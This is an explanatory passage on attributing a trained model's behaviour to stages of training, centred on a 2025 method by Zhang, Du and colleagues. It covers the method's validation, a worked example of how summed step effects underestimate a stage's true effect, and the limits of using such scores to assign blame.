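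One can also credit a stage of training. In *Accountability Attribution*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask how a model would have behaved if it had skipped every update in one stage and then continued training as before. Developers often train a model on general data and later on specialised data, so they may want to know which stage introduced a bias. The method adds up the estimated effects of every step in a stage, accounting for momentum, weight decay and changes in the learning rate.

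Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with real retraining. Across test images or texts, the correlation averaged about 0.95 for handwritten digits and ranged from 0.55 to 0.84 for photographs of faces, 0.74 to 0.98 for chest X-rays and 0.86 to 0.98 for online comments. In the face experiment, the classifier was supposed to recognise blonde hair but could also learn to rely on gender. Retraining without the two stages that had contributed most to predicting gender produced a model that predicted it less well, so the scores had identified stages that affected what the model learned.

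These correlations do not show that the method compares stages correctly, because it could underestimate the whole effect of a stage and still rank the test cases within it well. For example, suppose a stage in the one-weight model consists of two steps on the value 10 at a learning rate of 0.5, which take the weight from 0 to 7.5. Skipping either step alone would leave the weight at 5, so each step has an effect of 2.5, and the method adds these to get 5 for the stage. Skipping both would leave the weight at 0, so the stage's true effect is 7.5.

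The gap can be much larger in a long stage whose examples teach the same thing. With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, the estimates add up to about 0.3, while skipping the stage would change the weight by about 9.9. Adding up small effects therefore has the same redundancy problem as removing one example at a time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be less accurate when such interactions matter. For a few long stages, retraining without each one is a safer test if the developer has the resources.

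A stage is most informative when it has its own data. If a model learned from web pages and then from medical records, reshuffling within each stage leaves the same data in it, so the answer may change little. If someone cuts a shuffled run into ten parts, a new shuffle puts different examples in each part, so we learn little about the data by blaming the fourth part. A stage's score also depends on its learning rate and other settings. In a test on digits, lowering the learning rate in the second half of training lowered the scores of the steps in that half.

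Zhang and colleagues warn that people could use such scores to blame a collaborator unfairly. A team that trained the model last may score high partly because nobody trained it afterwards, and a team may score low if another stage repeated its work. The scores are more useful for deciding which stage to examine and retrain than for dividing blame between teams.
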